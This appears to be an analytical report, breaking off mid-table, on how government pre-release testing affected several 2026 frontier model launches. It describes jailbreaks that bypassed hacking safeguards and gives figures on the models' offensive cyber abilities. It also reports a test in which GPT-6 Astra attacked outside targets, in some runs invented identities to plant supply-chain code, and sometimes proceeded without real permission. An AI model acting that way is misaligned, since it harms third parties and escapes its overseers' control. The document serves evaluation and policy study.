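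## Did testing before launch change the models released in 2026?

The clearest change to follow a government test in 2026 was to the safeguards of OpenAI's GPT-5.5, leaving aside Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6, where other parts of the US government intervened. UK AISI bypassed GPT-5.5's safeguards and OpenAI updated them, but a technical problem prevented the institute from checking the updated safeguards. Anthropic's decision to keep Claude Mythos Preview off general sale and OpenAI's decision to slow its work on GPT-6 Astra affected customers far more, but both followed the companies' own tests.

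### Who limited access to Claude Mythos Preview?

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced Mythos Preview and said it would not make the model generally available. It offered the model to organisations that maintain important software, on the condition that they use it only for cybersecurity work. According to Anthropic's Transparency Hub, a summary of its safety practices, the company gave access to a group of launch partners and more than 40 other organisations.

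Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model attributes this decision to the company's own testing. Staff began using an early version widely on 24 February, after a 24-hour review to check that it would not damage the company's systems. They found that it could discover "zero-day" vulnerabilities, flaws that a program's makers do not yet know about, in major operating systems and web browsers. It could also write code to exploit them without human help. Anthropic wrote that it had chosen the limited release "based on these findings".

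In one test, Anthropic gave Mythos Preview 50 groups of crashes that an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, had found in version 147 of the Firefox browser. Anthropic asked it to turn them into a working attack on part of the browser, with some of the browser's other defences removed. Opus 4.6 had managed this only twice in several hundred attempts. Mythos Preview did it reliably, nearly always by picking out the same two bugs, and it still did better than older models when Anthropic removed those bugs. It also solved all 35 of the Cybench hacking challenges that Anthropic tried, in each of ten attempts. In US AISI's 2024 test, the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet had solved 13 of the full set of 40.

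No rule required the decision. Anthropic said the decision did not stem from the requirements of its Responsible Scaling Policy, and the company still formally assessed the risk of catastrophe as low.

Governments tested Mythos Preview before its release. Anthropic gave the model to outside groups "including government organizations", and says it took their results into account in its overall risk assessment. That passage does not name the governments, but one set of hacking results very probably came from UK AISI. The unnamed testers concluded that the model could attack "at least small-scale enterprise networks with weak security posture". In its document on GPT-5.5, OpenAI attributes the same phrase to UK AISI, followed by the same three examples of weak security. In an April post on Mythos Preview, UK AISI called the model "a step up over previous frontier models", as reported in MLex's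 *Claude Mythos a 'step up' from previous AI models, UK regulator finds*. The anonymous results in Anthropic's document end with almost the same words.

These testers used cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that an attacker has to work through one machine at a time. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete one, an imitation of a company's network that the testers estimated would take an expert more than 10 hours. The model could also use known flaws to escape a "sandbox", a sealed-off environment for running untrusted programs. It failed on a range that imitated industrial equipment, and it found no new way out of a sandbox that was properly configured and up to date. The testers noted that its performance was still improving when it reached their limit on computing, so these results are a minimum.

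Findings like these would have supported a limited release, and Anthropic may well have had them before it decided. But Anthropic explained its decision by citing new flaws in real software, and the ranges tested only common weaknesses that their designers had built in, such as outdated programs and reused passwords. Anthropic would probably have made the same choice if no government had tested the model. The government results added some outside confirmation that the model's abilities were as unusual as Anthropic claimed.

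The limited release also left less for a safeguard test to change, because Anthropic monitored requests for misuse but did not block the ones its classifiers flagged. It had vetted all the users and wanted defenders to be able to work freely. It planned to start blocking flagged requests in models for general release.

CAISI's role is less clear. The Transparency Hub lists both CAISI and UK AISI among the organisations that have tested Anthropic's models, but does not specify there which models each one tested.

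### What the institutes found in GPT-5.5

OpenAI launched GPT-5.5 on 23 April, about two weeks after Mythos Preview. In 2024 the company had devoted only one sentence to the government tests of o1, but its *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) has separate sections on CAISI and UK AISI, with results. Both institutes received a version representative of the one OpenAI planned to launch, and another that refused fewer hacking requests. CAISI's specialists used the first version and switched to the second when the first refused a request.

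CAISI found that GPT-5.5 did better than earlier GPT models on a set of hacking challenges and on a test of finding vulnerabilities. When its specialists tested the model by hand, they found it only marginally better than GPT-5.3-Codex, an OpenAI model specialised in programming. CAISI also tested the model's abilities in biology.

UK AISI gave more detailed figures for hacking.

| UK AISI's test | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.4 |
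|---|---|---|
| Expert-level tasks, solved within five attempts | 90.5% ± 12.9 | 71.4% ± 19.8 |
| Expert-level tasks, solved in one attempt | 66.7% ± 15.9 | 52.4% ± 19.2 |
| Simulated attack on a corporate network | Completed in 1 of 10 attempts | Never completed |

The error ranges are wide because there were few tasks. The percentages are consistent with a set of 21 tasks, which would mean GPT-5.5 solved 19 within five attempts and GPT-5.4 solved 15. UK AISI judged GPT-5.5 the strongest model overall that it had tested on these tasks, though its lead was within the margin of error.

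The corporate network attack had 32 steps, and the institute estimated that an expert would need 20 hours to complete it. The most successful model had completed it in 3 of 10 attempts. OpenAI did not name that model, but it was presumably Mythos Preview. With so few attempts, the difference between one success and three could easily be luck. Like Mythos Preview, GPT-5.5 failed on a range that simulated an industrial control system.

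UK AISI's results for GPT-5.5 and Claude Mythos were therefore fairly similar, but the companies made opposite decisions about access. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* pointed out that people could already use GPT-5.5 in ChatGPT while Anthropic was still limiting Mythos to a small group. So the institute's findings probably did not determine who got access to either model.

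The companies' own evidence differed more. OpenAI had GPT-5.5 spend several days at a time searching for flaws in widely used, well-defended software, including browsers. The model found some promising weaknesses but never turned one into a complete working attack. OpenAI therefore rated the model's hacking ability "High" rather than "Critical", the top level in its safety policy, the Preparedness Framework. Anthropic had reported that Mythos Preview could often complete such attacks. The difference in access may reflect a real difference in ability that UK AISI's ranges were not designed to detect.

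### The GPT-5.5 jailbreak and the missing check

UK AISI also tested GPT-5.5's safeguards against hacking. It found a universal jailbreak that got forbidden answers to every malicious request OpenAI had supplied, including in longer tasks where the model used tools over several turns. The jailbreak took an expert six hours to develop. It was probably the attack on ChatGPT that The New York Times described in May.

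OpenAI wrote that it "subsequently made several updates to the safeguard stack". It did not say what the updates were or explicitly attribute them to the jailbreak. But the sentence comes directly after the description of the attack, in a passage about UK AISI's testing, so it is reasonable to treat the updates as a response.

UK AISI then tried to check whether the updates worked but could not. OpenAI said the version it had given the institute had a "configuration issue". The Decoder, citing the institute's account, reported the same problem.

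To check such a fix, a tester would first repeat the original attack, which takes much less time than inventing it. If that failed, the tester would try changing the attack to get around the new defences, which might take hours or days. Neither result is very informative unless the tested version has the same settings as the public one. Otherwise, an attack might succeed only because a filter is missing, or fail only because the filters are stricter than the public ones.

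OpenAI had some other evidence that its safeguards had improved. It had hired outside experts to attack them, and reported that the launch version blocked every serious hacking jailbreak it had verified from their attacks. It did not say whether it had retried UK AISI's jailbreak. Digital Today reported that OpenAI had applied a patch but that the final safety check was never completed.

In 2025, UK AISI was able to retest OpenAI's biology safeguards after repairs. This time, OpenAI launched before the institute could confirm that the repairs worked. OpenAI's internal safety group had concluded that the safeguards were sufficient. OpenAI could probably have supplied a correctly configured version and had the attack repeated within days, so it evidently did not consider the institute's confirmation necessary for launch.

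GPT-5.5 also came with new restrictions. OpenAI limited the most dangerous kinds of hacking help, such as searching for vulnerabilities on a large scale or chaining several into one attack, to people it had vetted through a programme called Trusted Access for Cyber. It said tests of its models' abilities had informed this choice, but didn't specify whose tests. A panel of security experts also advised it on where to draw the line between defensive work and misuse. The institutes' results may have contributed, but the restrictions would have made sense based on OpenAI's own tests alone, in which GPT-5.5 completed 14 of 15 simulated attacks.

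### Why OpenAI slowed GPT-6 Astra

On 7 August, OpenAI said it "cannot rule out" that Astra, a model it was still developing, had reached the Critical level for hacking in its Preparedness Framework. A model at that level can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them, without a person guiding each step. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* reported that the company reached this view after internal evaluations. OpenAI would slow development until it had the right safeguards, as the framework required, and test the model more before any release.

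The slowdown had a second cause, which was also internal. Other OpenAI models had recently been involved in a security incident at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, and OpenAI was already tightening its controls on training and testing. Earlier that week, a member of its technical staff had told a security conference that the company was "consciously slowing down research to enhance security". OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes the measures that followed:

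- OpenAI encrypted its stored copies of Astra and restricted access to them.
- It monitored all work in which Astra models used tools, with staff on call to stop a task.
- It required new versions to pass tests of their behaviour before staff could use them widely.
- It paused any work that did not comply.

The government seems to have had no part in the decision. A White House official told Axios that OpenAI had "voluntarily informed the administration of their plans to delay the release". The White House had an interest in describing its dealings with AI companies as voluntary, but its account agrees with OpenAI's. Neither Axios's article nor the section of OpenAI's document on Astra's hacking abilities mentions a test by CAISI. The outside tester OpenAI cites in that section is Irregular, a private security company, which found that Astra could solve 86 of 226 difficult challenges involving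 real software and hardware, compared with 34 for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

OpenAI's own experts also watched Astra attack a browser and the core of an operating system, and gave it no ideas. After 29 hours, the model had a working attack on a version of the browser without some of its usual protections. Adapting the attack to the official version took another 12 hours. Its attack on the operating system succeeded within 12 hours. OpenAI confirmed the Critical rating when it launched Astra on 3 September.

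The launch came 27 days after the announcement. A federal review under the June executive order can last up to 30 days, so one could have taken up most of that time, but the gap is not evidence that a review took place. The gap also does not show how long the slowdown delayed the launch, because OpenAI had not announced a launch date.

OpenAI also released Astra in phases, at first only to businesses so that they could deal with vulnerabilities, according to Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026). Like the slowdown, the phased release followed from the Critical rating.

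OpenAI had decided in advance what it would do if a model reached the Critical level. There was no similar rule for a jailbreak found by UK AISI, so OpenAI could fix GPT-5.5 as it saw fit and launch on its own schedule. Whether a company has committed to a response in advance may matter more than who makes the finding. If an institute had been the first to show that Astra could break into well-defended systems by itself, the same policy would presumably have applied. But an institute would have to produce that evidence before the company's own staff, who see the model earlier and can test it for longer.

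### What UK AISI found in Astra

UK AISI tested Astra mainly for a different kind of risk, that the model would do harmful things nobody had asked for. OpenAI included the results in the document it published at launch, and does not list them among its later revisions. So the institute had apparently done at least some of this testing before the release, although it did not publish its own report until 28 September.

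The institute gave Astra difficult hacking exercises in a simulated environment. Earlier attempts at each exercise had failed, and internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. Other AI models simulated the internet, so Astra could not reach any real system. The institute wanted to see whether Astra would keep to the exercise or attack outside targets that might help it succeed.

When the instructions did not mention the internet, Astra attacked outside targets in 60 of 499 runs, or 12%. Some of these were supply-chain attacks, in which an attacker plants malicious code in software that other programs depend on. In some runs, Astra first invented identities and made useful contributions to a software project to win the developers' trust. When the instructions more explicitly ruled out internet access, the number fell to 2 of 500 runs.

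In most cases Astra asked the user for permission, but it sometimes went ahead after only automated replies. It also often considered in its written reasoning that the environment might be simulated. The results are much less worrying if it attacks only when it correctly believes the environment is simulated. UK AISI was running further experiments to find out whether that is the case.

The title of AISI's September post was blunter than OpenAI's summary. AISI wrote that Astra carried out this kind of activity "more frequently than previous OpenAI models". OpenAI had introduced Astra as better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol, meaning more likely to do what people intended and stay within its permissions. In simulations of 54,218 coding tasks by OpenAI staff, the company's monitor had flagged serious misbehaviour 34 times by Astra and 73 times by GPT-5.6 Sol.

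Both results could be right, because ordinary coding work rarely gives a model reason to attack someone else's software. A more direct comparison is with OpenAI's "honeypot" test, in which the model works on a hacking problem near a vulnerable server that it has no permission to attack. GPT-5.6 Sol attacked the server in 59.6% of cases and Astra never did. On UK AISI's test, however, Astra still went out of bounds about one time in eight unless the instructions clearly forbade it. This is a good argument for having outsiders design their own tests, because a company may train a model, even unintentionally, to do well in situations that resemble the ones it knows how to measure.

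OpenAI did not report changing Astra in response to UK AISI's testing. It launched the model with a new system that looks for unauthorised actions and can pause a conversation, which might catch some of the behaviour UK AISI saw. But OpenAI says it based this system on the monitoring it already used internally. On 9 September it revised its document to make a more cautious claim, warning that finding no failures in its own tests did not prove the model reliable in other settings. OpenAI did not attribute the revision to UK AISI.

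UK AISI's tests also suggested that, without writing out its reasoning, Astra could handle tasks perhaps ten times as long as earlier models could. This makes the model harder to monitor, because there is less reasoning to read. OpenAI had found a similar increase, and said it had no current plans to offer customers a setting that turns the reasoning off. It gave no sign that it had previously planned to offer one, so this doesn't count as a change.

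OpenAI may have had little time to act on any late finding. It did not say how long UK AISI had to test Astra, but Apollo Research, which also tested the model's behaviour, had three days with a nearly finished version. Apollo thought its test could not provide substantial evidence either way, because the test was so short and Astra often suspected it was being tested.

### Counting the effects

The table counts each of the three launches once, by the most substantial change linked to a government test.

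| Kind of effect | Number | Launch |
|---|---|---|
| Changed date | 0 | |
| Changed access | 0 | |
| Changed model | 0 | |
| Changed safeguards | 1 | GPT-5.5 |
| Changed document only | 2 | Mythos Preview, GPT-6 Astra |
| Unclear, not counted above | | CAISI's part, if any, in testing Mythos Preview and GPT-6 Astra |

The classification of Mythos Preview depends on the inference that UK AISI produced the anonymous hacking results. If Anthropic had those results when it chose the limited release, and they influenced that choice, the launch should be classified under access instead. The classification of GPT-5.5 is more certain, although its entry records only that OpenAI changed the safeguards, not whether the changes worked.

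The companies' own tests led to bigger changes at two of the same launches. Access to Mythos Preview was limited, and Astra got a slower schedule and a phased release.

The count excludes Gemini 4 Argon, Muse Wonder, Claude Fable 5.2, Mythos 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, though testing may have changed them too. The table does not include a model just because its company has a general agreement with an institute. For example, Google's agreement with CAISI does not show whether CAISI tested Gemini 4 Argon or whether Google changed the model as a result.

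## What part did government testing play in the withdrawal and return of Claude Fable 5?

On the evidence so far, a government test did not cause the withdrawal of Claude Fable 5. On 12 June 2026, three days after the launch, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign users when Amazon reported a way past the model's safeguards. CAISI, the department's testing body, played a clearer part in the model's return because it tested the repaired safeguards.

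### The launch on 9 June

Anthropic launched Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on the same day, as one underlying model with different protections. Mythos 5 had no safeguards against its use for hacking and went only to vetted partners in Project Glasswing, the programme that had given defenders access to Mythos Preview since April. Fable 5 went on general sale with classifiers meant to block access to the model's most dangerous abilities. When a classifier flagged a request in one of Anthropic's apps, a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered it instead.

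Without safeguards, the model produced a working attack in 88.4% of attempts on the Firefox test that Anthropic had also given Mythos Preview. Opus 4.8 did so in 8.8%. Anthropic therefore set the classifiers to block many requests that were probably harmless, which it calls a "safety margin". A jailbreak is minor if it only gets answers that were blocked out of caution, and serious if it gets real help with an attack. Much of the later dispute was about whether the jailbreak Amazon had found was minor or serious.

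### What the testers knew before the launch

UK AISI tested the model's hacking abilities and its safeguards separately. It found Mythos 5 about as strong at hacking as Mythos Preview. Mythos 5 completed a simulated attack on a company network in 6 of 10 attempts, and the institute judged that it could attack small, weakly defended networks once it had access to them.

For the safeguard test, Anthropic gave UK AISI the launch version of Fable 5's protections against hacking. Within a few hours, testers had a jailbreak that got answers to single requests, including requests about finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. After about two more days, they could sometimes get the model to take several malicious steps in a row with its tools, but could not yet get it to complete a long attack reliably. In findings included in Anthropic's system card, UK AISI called these "interim results from a compressed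 testing window". The institute was still testing when the model launched. Anthropic also acknowledged in its launch announcement that the institute had made progress towards a universal jailbreak in a brief initial window.

Anthropic did not report fixing this weakness before the launch, and it would have had little time. It had expected the classifiers to withstand several days of continuous attack by top experts. UK AISI's result came close to contradicting that expectation, though the institute had not found what Anthropic calls a universal jailbreak, which unblocks most or all hacking tasks.

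Other testers had less success. In a public competition, people made about 100,000 attempts to jailbreak Opus 4.8, which had protections similar to Fable 5's, and found two jailbreaks that each worked on only one task. Trajectory Labs, a private testing company, also attacked Opus 4.8. It needed five days to adapt an earlier attack to the launch version of the safeguards, and then used it to exploit a Firefox vulnerability. A partner that Anthropic did not name tried 30 public jailbreaks on Fable 5 itself, and none got an answer to a harmful request.

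The US government's role in these tests is harder to establish. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* lists the US government among those that tried to break the safeguards in the weeks before launch. But the system card's chapter on hacking does not mention CAISI or attribute any result to an American agency. Neither Anthropic nor the government has reported that CAISI found a serious weakness before 9 June.

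Anthropic told the government the launch date several times and the government did not object, according to a source close to the company in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). Officials had told Anthropic that this release would be the first test case for Trump's executive order of 2 June, according to several sources in Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*. But they had not yet worked out the details of that order, so Anthropic had no settled review to pass, and the lack of an objection is weak evidence that anyone in government had judged the safeguards good enough.

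### From Amazon's report to the shutdown

Researchers at Amazon, which has invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic, found a way past Fable 5's safeguards within about two days of the launch and told Anthropic. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reconstructs what followed from interviews with more than half a dozen people involved. On Thursday 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, brought up the finding during a call with White House officials about something else. They encouraged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, and he did so the same day. Jassy also told Bessent that he was worried about the hacking abilities of every leading developer's models.

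At least five other companies called senior officials that evening and the next morning, according to Axios. Fortune (2026) reported that it was unclear whether Amazon had tested the model on its own initiative or at the White House's request. If the White House did ask, the government in effect commissioned a test after the launch, but from a company rather than its own institute.

An official told Axios that the administration had spent hours on Friday morning trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5, but a source at Anthropic said the company got a call at 1 p.m. giving it 90 minutes to take down both models, with no details of the threat. At 5:21 p.m., a letter arrived from Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, requiring government approval before Anthropic could offer either model to users abroad or to foreign nationals anywhere, including the company's own foreign staff. Anthropic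 could not check its users' nationality, so by about 10 p.m. it had shut off both models for everyone. This was the first time the administration had ordered an AI company to restrict access to a model, according to the Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it*.

None of these accounts cites a finding by either institute as a reason for the order. The government has not published the order, as Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* pointed out, and Anthropic said the letter did not explain the security concern. A private finding by CAISI or an intelligence agency could therefore have contributed. But people on both sides start their accounts with Amazon's report.

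UK AISI had already bypassed the same safeguards, also with requests about vulnerabilities, and its findings had been public since launch day. The two findings sounded similar, though there is no evidence that the jailbreaks worked the same way. Only Amazon's led to any visible action, which may have had more to do with who reported it, and to whom, than with how serious it was. Jassy spoke directly to a cabinet member, while UK AISI's findings took up less than a page of a system card more than 300 pages long.

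### Was the order justified?

The administration's main argument was about Anthropic's conduct. David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, said the company had refused to fix the jailbreak, according to Tom's Hardware. A senior official accused it of "recklessness" in an interview with Fox Business. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that the order would never have come if Anthropic had moved to fix the problem or pause access. People close to Anthropic denied that it had refused anything and said it had no details to act on. The two sides also disagreed about whether Anthropic had claimed that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, was at a wellness retreat and out of reach. Most of these people were anonymous and all had an interest in the outcome, so their accounts do little to resolve the dispute.

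A better argument for intervening starts from Anthropic's own warnings. The company had repeatedly said that models of this class had hacking skills too dangerous for the general public, and it justified selling Fable 5 by the strength of the model's safeguards. If Amazon could get past them in two days, and UK AISI could partly do so in hours, it was reasonable to worry about what a criminal group might do in a month. One official told Axios that other companies' models were not a comparable threat because they had not reached the level of Mythos.

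Anthropic replied that Amazon had not obtained anything at that level. The researchers had got Fable 5 to identify some software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code demonstrating how to exploit one. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could all identify the same vulnerabilities. Every model Anthropic tested, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its small models, could produce the same demonstration. Anthropic concluded that the jailbreak had reached only routine defensive work inside the safety margin. Fox Business, however, had reported that the workaround gave access to the model's full hacking abilities.

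Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security, read Amazon's report at Anthropic's request. She told Axios that the government's response "seems way out of line" with the report's contents, and The Decoder quoted her calling the order an "own goal" for national security. CyberScoop reported that dozens of security experts signed an open letter asking the administration to "Free Fable".

Anthropic's comparison is good evidence of what Amazon's researchers obtained, although the company ran it itself. It is weaker evidence of what else the same jailbreak could have unlocked. Testing that would require trying the jailbreak on tasks that only a Mythos-class model can do, and Anthropic did not describe such a test. It said only that the jailbreaks reported so far had been minor.

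The jailbreak also doesn't explain why the order covered Mythos 5, which had no hacking safeguards to bypass. Concern about foreign access is a more likely reason. Herrera and Nolan, citing The Washington Post, wrote that the administration had approved 111 organisations to receive Mythos, many of them abroad, and that Anthropic later added about 50 more. One was a South Korean telecommunications company that officials suspected of links to China. A source close to Anthropic said Anthropic had quickly cut off a telecommunications company when the government asked. According to the Post, the National Security Agency was pushing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out. The Post's story makes Amazon's tip look less decisive, and Gizmodo noted that the Post's owner, Jeff Bezos, is also Amazon's executive chairman.

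Others suspected a political motive. The administration had earlier labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk" in a dispute over military use of its models, and Senator Mark Warner questioned whether the order was based on objective security concerns. Sacks denied that it was connected to the earlier disputes.

On the public evidence, the government had good reason to demand a quick repair. It had much less reason to issue an order that was bound to make both models unavailable to everyone, unless it knew something it has not disclosed. Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe launches, but wanted a transparent process set out in law. The company warned that if a narrow jailbreak were enough to recall a model, nobody could launch one.

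### The repair and CAISI's test

Senior technical staff from Anthropic reached Washington on Sunday 14 June, but by Tuesday the talks had stalled. Officials reportedly insisted on safeguards that nobody could bypass, which many experts consider impossible with current methods. The government eventually accepted much less. Anthropic trained a new classifier to block the technique in Amazon's report, and said the classifier blocked it in more than 99% of cases. In the rest, the company said, the model might give some information, but not enough to help an attacker. The new classifier also blocked harmless requests more often during ordinary coding and debugging.

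The 99% figure covers one technique. Anthropic did not say how many attempts it was based on or how well the classifier worked against altered versions of the attack. The practical benefit may also have been small, because Fable 5 passes blocked requests to Opus 4.8, one of the models that Anthropic said could find the same vulnerabilities.

CAISI reviewed the safeguards before the government lifted the controls, according to Tom's Hardware. Anthropic wrote that CAISI's researchers "tested both our prior and new safeguards and agree that they are extraordinarily strong". CAISI does not appear to have published its own account, so outsiders don't know how long it tested, which attacks it tried, or whether it had any reservations.

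If Anthropic reported the testers' verdict accurately, it applies to both the old and new safeguards. That is awkward for the Commerce Department, because its own testers praised the safeguards whose failure had led to the order. The verdict also doesn't show how much the new classifier improved those safeguards.

Mythos 5 came back first, on 26 June, when the government let Anthropic restore it to a set of approved American organisations. The new classifier can hardly have been the reason, because Mythos 5 runs without the hacking safeguards. *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (Miller, 2026) reports that the department lifted the controls on both models on 30 June after reviewing the security concerns. The controls had lasted 18 days, according to Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026). Fable 5 returned to customers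 worldwide on 1 July, while Anthropic was still negotiating wider access to Mythos 5.

Lutnick said his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5", as quoted in Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. CAISI's test was probably part of that analysis. The test may have decided whether officials ended the restriction, or it may have given them a technical reason to do what they already wanted.

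### What Anthropic promised

Anthropic made four commitments when the controls came off:

- It would give the US government expanded early access to models that significantly advance abilities relevant to national security, along with their safeguards. Its staff would work beside the government's testers.
- It would quickly tell officials about significant jailbreaks and share the new safeguards it built in response, so that the government could test them.
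- It would set up teams for joint research and provide computing power for government testing.
- It would work with the government and other companies towards a shared, voluntary standard for security and testing.

The first two could make later tests more useful, especially if CAISI gets the safeguards early enough for Anthropic to fix them before launch. But Anthropic did not promise to give testers a minimum amount of time or to postpone a release if they objected.

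Anthropic also began drafting a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It would score each jailbreak on how much ability an attacker gains beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone can turn it into a real attack, and how easily others can find it. Anthropic says Amazon's jailbreak would score low on the first two. An agreed scale might have helped both sides discuss the jailbreak's severity on 12 June, rather than whether Anthropic was taking the matter seriously.

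### Who caused each change

| Kind of effect | What changed | Who caused it |
|---|---|---|
| Date | No known change to the launch on 9 June | |
| Access | Both models went offline worldwide, then returned in stages | The Commerce Department, after Amazon's report; Anthropic extended the shutdown to Americans because it could not check nationality |
| Model | No reported change to the underlying model | |
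| Safeguards | A new classifier for Fable 5 | Anthropic, in response to Amazon's report and the order; CAISI tested the result |
| Document | The system card included UK AISI's findings at launch | UK AISI and Anthropic |

The change in access was far larger than any that followed a government test in 2024 or 2025, but no institute's finding is known to have prompted it. CAISI may have contributed to the models' return. UK AISI's test is less likely to have influenced any of the changes, even though it exposed a weakness in the safeguards before Amazon did. Anthropic revised the system card on 11 and 25 June, but none of the revisions it listed concerned either jailbreak.

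## Did government testing delay GPT-5.6?

The US government probably delayed the general release of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 by up to two weeks, but nobody has reported a CAISI finding that caused the delay. Two White House offices asked OpenAI to start with a small group of approved customers, because officials thought the model's hacking abilities were close to those of Anthropic's Mythos models. CAISI then tested the model further, and OpenAI released it to everyone on 9 July 2026, 13 days after the restricted launch.

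### From private previews to general release

GPT-5.6 is a family of three models. Sol is the most capable, Terra costs less, and Luna is the fastest and cheapest. OpenAI had been working with the administration on the release since before 12 June, when Anthropic shut off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 under the Commerce Department's order. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* cites a source who said the White House had been able to preview the new model's abilities.

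| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 3 June | Four private organisations began attacking the model's safeguards for OpenAI |
| 24 June | Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, discussed the model with Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary |
| 25 June | The Information reported the White House's request and a memo from Altman to his staff |
| 26 June | OpenAI launched a restricted preview |
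| 7 July | Axios reported a "green light" for a wide release, and OpenAI announced the date that night |
| 9 July | OpenAI released all three models to the public |

About 20 customers had approval at the start of the preview, according to AsiaOne's *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (2026). OpenAI did not name them. They could use the models through OpenAI's developer interface and its programming tool, Codex, but not in ChatGPT. According to *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo*, approved organisations could also use versions with relaxed safeguards.

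Under the June executive order, the government's review comes before any trusted partner gets the model. Officials had not yet worked out the details, so they and OpenAI improvised, and the partners used GPT-5.6 while the government was still testing it.

### Who asked for the limit

The request came from two White House offices, the Office of the National Cyber Director and the Office of Science and Technology Policy. Axios described it as the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch. No source reports a request from CAISI itself. CP24's *OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 rollout after Trump administration request* (2026) reports that companies were unsure which agency was in charge, since the order against Anthropic had come from the Commerce Department.

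In practice, the White House had some ties to the testers. That spring, Lutnick had reportedly invited Sean Cairncross and Michael Kratsios, the heads of the same two White House offices, to co-manage CAISI. Lutnick also wanted to be sure that all relevant parts of the government had "tested and approved" GPT-5.6, in the words of Axios' report on his conversation with Altman. If CAISI had any early results, the officials who made the request could probably have seen them.

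### What were the 13 days for?

Three things could explain the gap: a policy of restricting models as capable as Mythos, the time CAISI needed to finish its tests, or something CAISI found.

The policy is the best explanation for the request. Axios' source said the government had intervened because GPT-5.6 had "Mythos-like" capability, and added, "This is what's happening with models of that caliber." CP24's source said OpenAI and the administration both saw the model as "on par" with Mythos. Neither source mentioned a specific test result or a flaw in the safeguards.

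Whether the comparison with Mythos was right depends on the test. ExploitBench measures how far a model gets in turning each of 41 known flaws in a browser component into an attack. Sol scored 73.5% and Mythos Preview 74.2%. Sol also completed UK AISI's simulated attack on a corporate network in 7 of 10 attempts, compared with 2 of 10 for GPT-5.5.

Other results put Sol further behind. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) reports that in tests on the Firefox and Chromium browsers, Sol found bugs and some building blocks of an attack but never assembled a complete one by itself. Anthropic had reported that Mythos Preview could often do this. Sol also solved 19 of 197 challenges involving current software and hardware from the security company Irregular. GPT-5.5 had solved 11 of 205, and Irregular judged Sol's hacking abilities equal to GPT-5.5's or slightly stronger. The blogger thezvi,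 in *GPT-5.6*, concluded from OpenAI's preview document that Sol was a substantial improvement but "still short of Mythos".

The limit also covered Terra and Luna. In OpenAI's own hacking challenges, Luna did worse than GPT-5.5, which anyone could already use. A worrying test result for Sol would have been a poor reason to hold back Luna, so the limit looks more like a decision about the whole product. But it is unclear whether the White House asked for a limit on all three models or OpenAI preferred to launch them together.

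The time needed for testing probably helped determine when the limit ended. Quartz (2026) reported that the administration had asked for a staggered release while federal agencies evaluated the model. According to Axios, the "green light" came after additional testing by CAISI and more meetings, and OpenAI's technical experts had stayed in Washington to answer questions. However, CAISI had also tested GPT-5.5 before its April launch, and OpenAI released that model without such a limit on customers. So officials chose to make most customers wait for the testing, which did not in itself require a restricted launch.

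Of the three explanations, a finding by CAISI has the least support. The request came before the additional tests, and so did Altman's memo of 25 June, in which he hoped to release the model a "couple of weeks later". The wait was about that long. If CAISI had found a serious problem, the launch would probably have slipped further, unless OpenAI could fix the problem quickly.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), published on the day of the general release, also does not include CAISI's results in its biology and hacking sections. OpenAI's document on GPT-5.5 had included CAISI's results on both subjects. The government may have wanted to keep the new results private, or OpenAI may have finished the system card before CAISI finished testing. The public knows less about CAISI's findings on GPT-5.6 than on GPT-5.5, even though CAISI's tests reportedly mattered to the GPT-5.6 launch.

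### Would OpenAI have launched sooner?

The 13-day gap may not equal the delay, because OpenAI had not announced an earlier date for the general release and may not have been fully ready on 26 June. *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026) reported that people would spend two more weeks attacking the safeguards before the launch. The four private organisations began work on 3 June and continued for more than a month, so they must still have been working when the preview started.

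OpenAI also gave its own reasons for caution. It said in its announcement that it was adding stronger safeguards and "a phased release" because the model's abilities had improved so much, and because benchmarks cannot capture every way people might use a model or combine it with other tools.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026) reports that the company judged its safeguards sufficient "for the preview period". By 9 July, it had judged them sufficient for general availability. The change could mean that the safeguards needed more work in June, or only that OpenAI had first assessed them for the preview alone.

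On the other hand, OpenAI wrote that it was starting with a limited preview at the government's request, and Altman told his staff that this was not the company's preferred approach. OpenAI would have had little reason to complain if it had already planned the same two weeks of restricted access. Most likely, it would have launched more widely in late June and continued testing afterwards, as it had with earlier models, but used the enforced wait to do more of that testing first.

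### What changed between the two launches

OpenAI's documents of 26 June and 9 July differ in several ways that concern safeguards and access.

| Subject | 26 June | 9 July |
|---|---|---|
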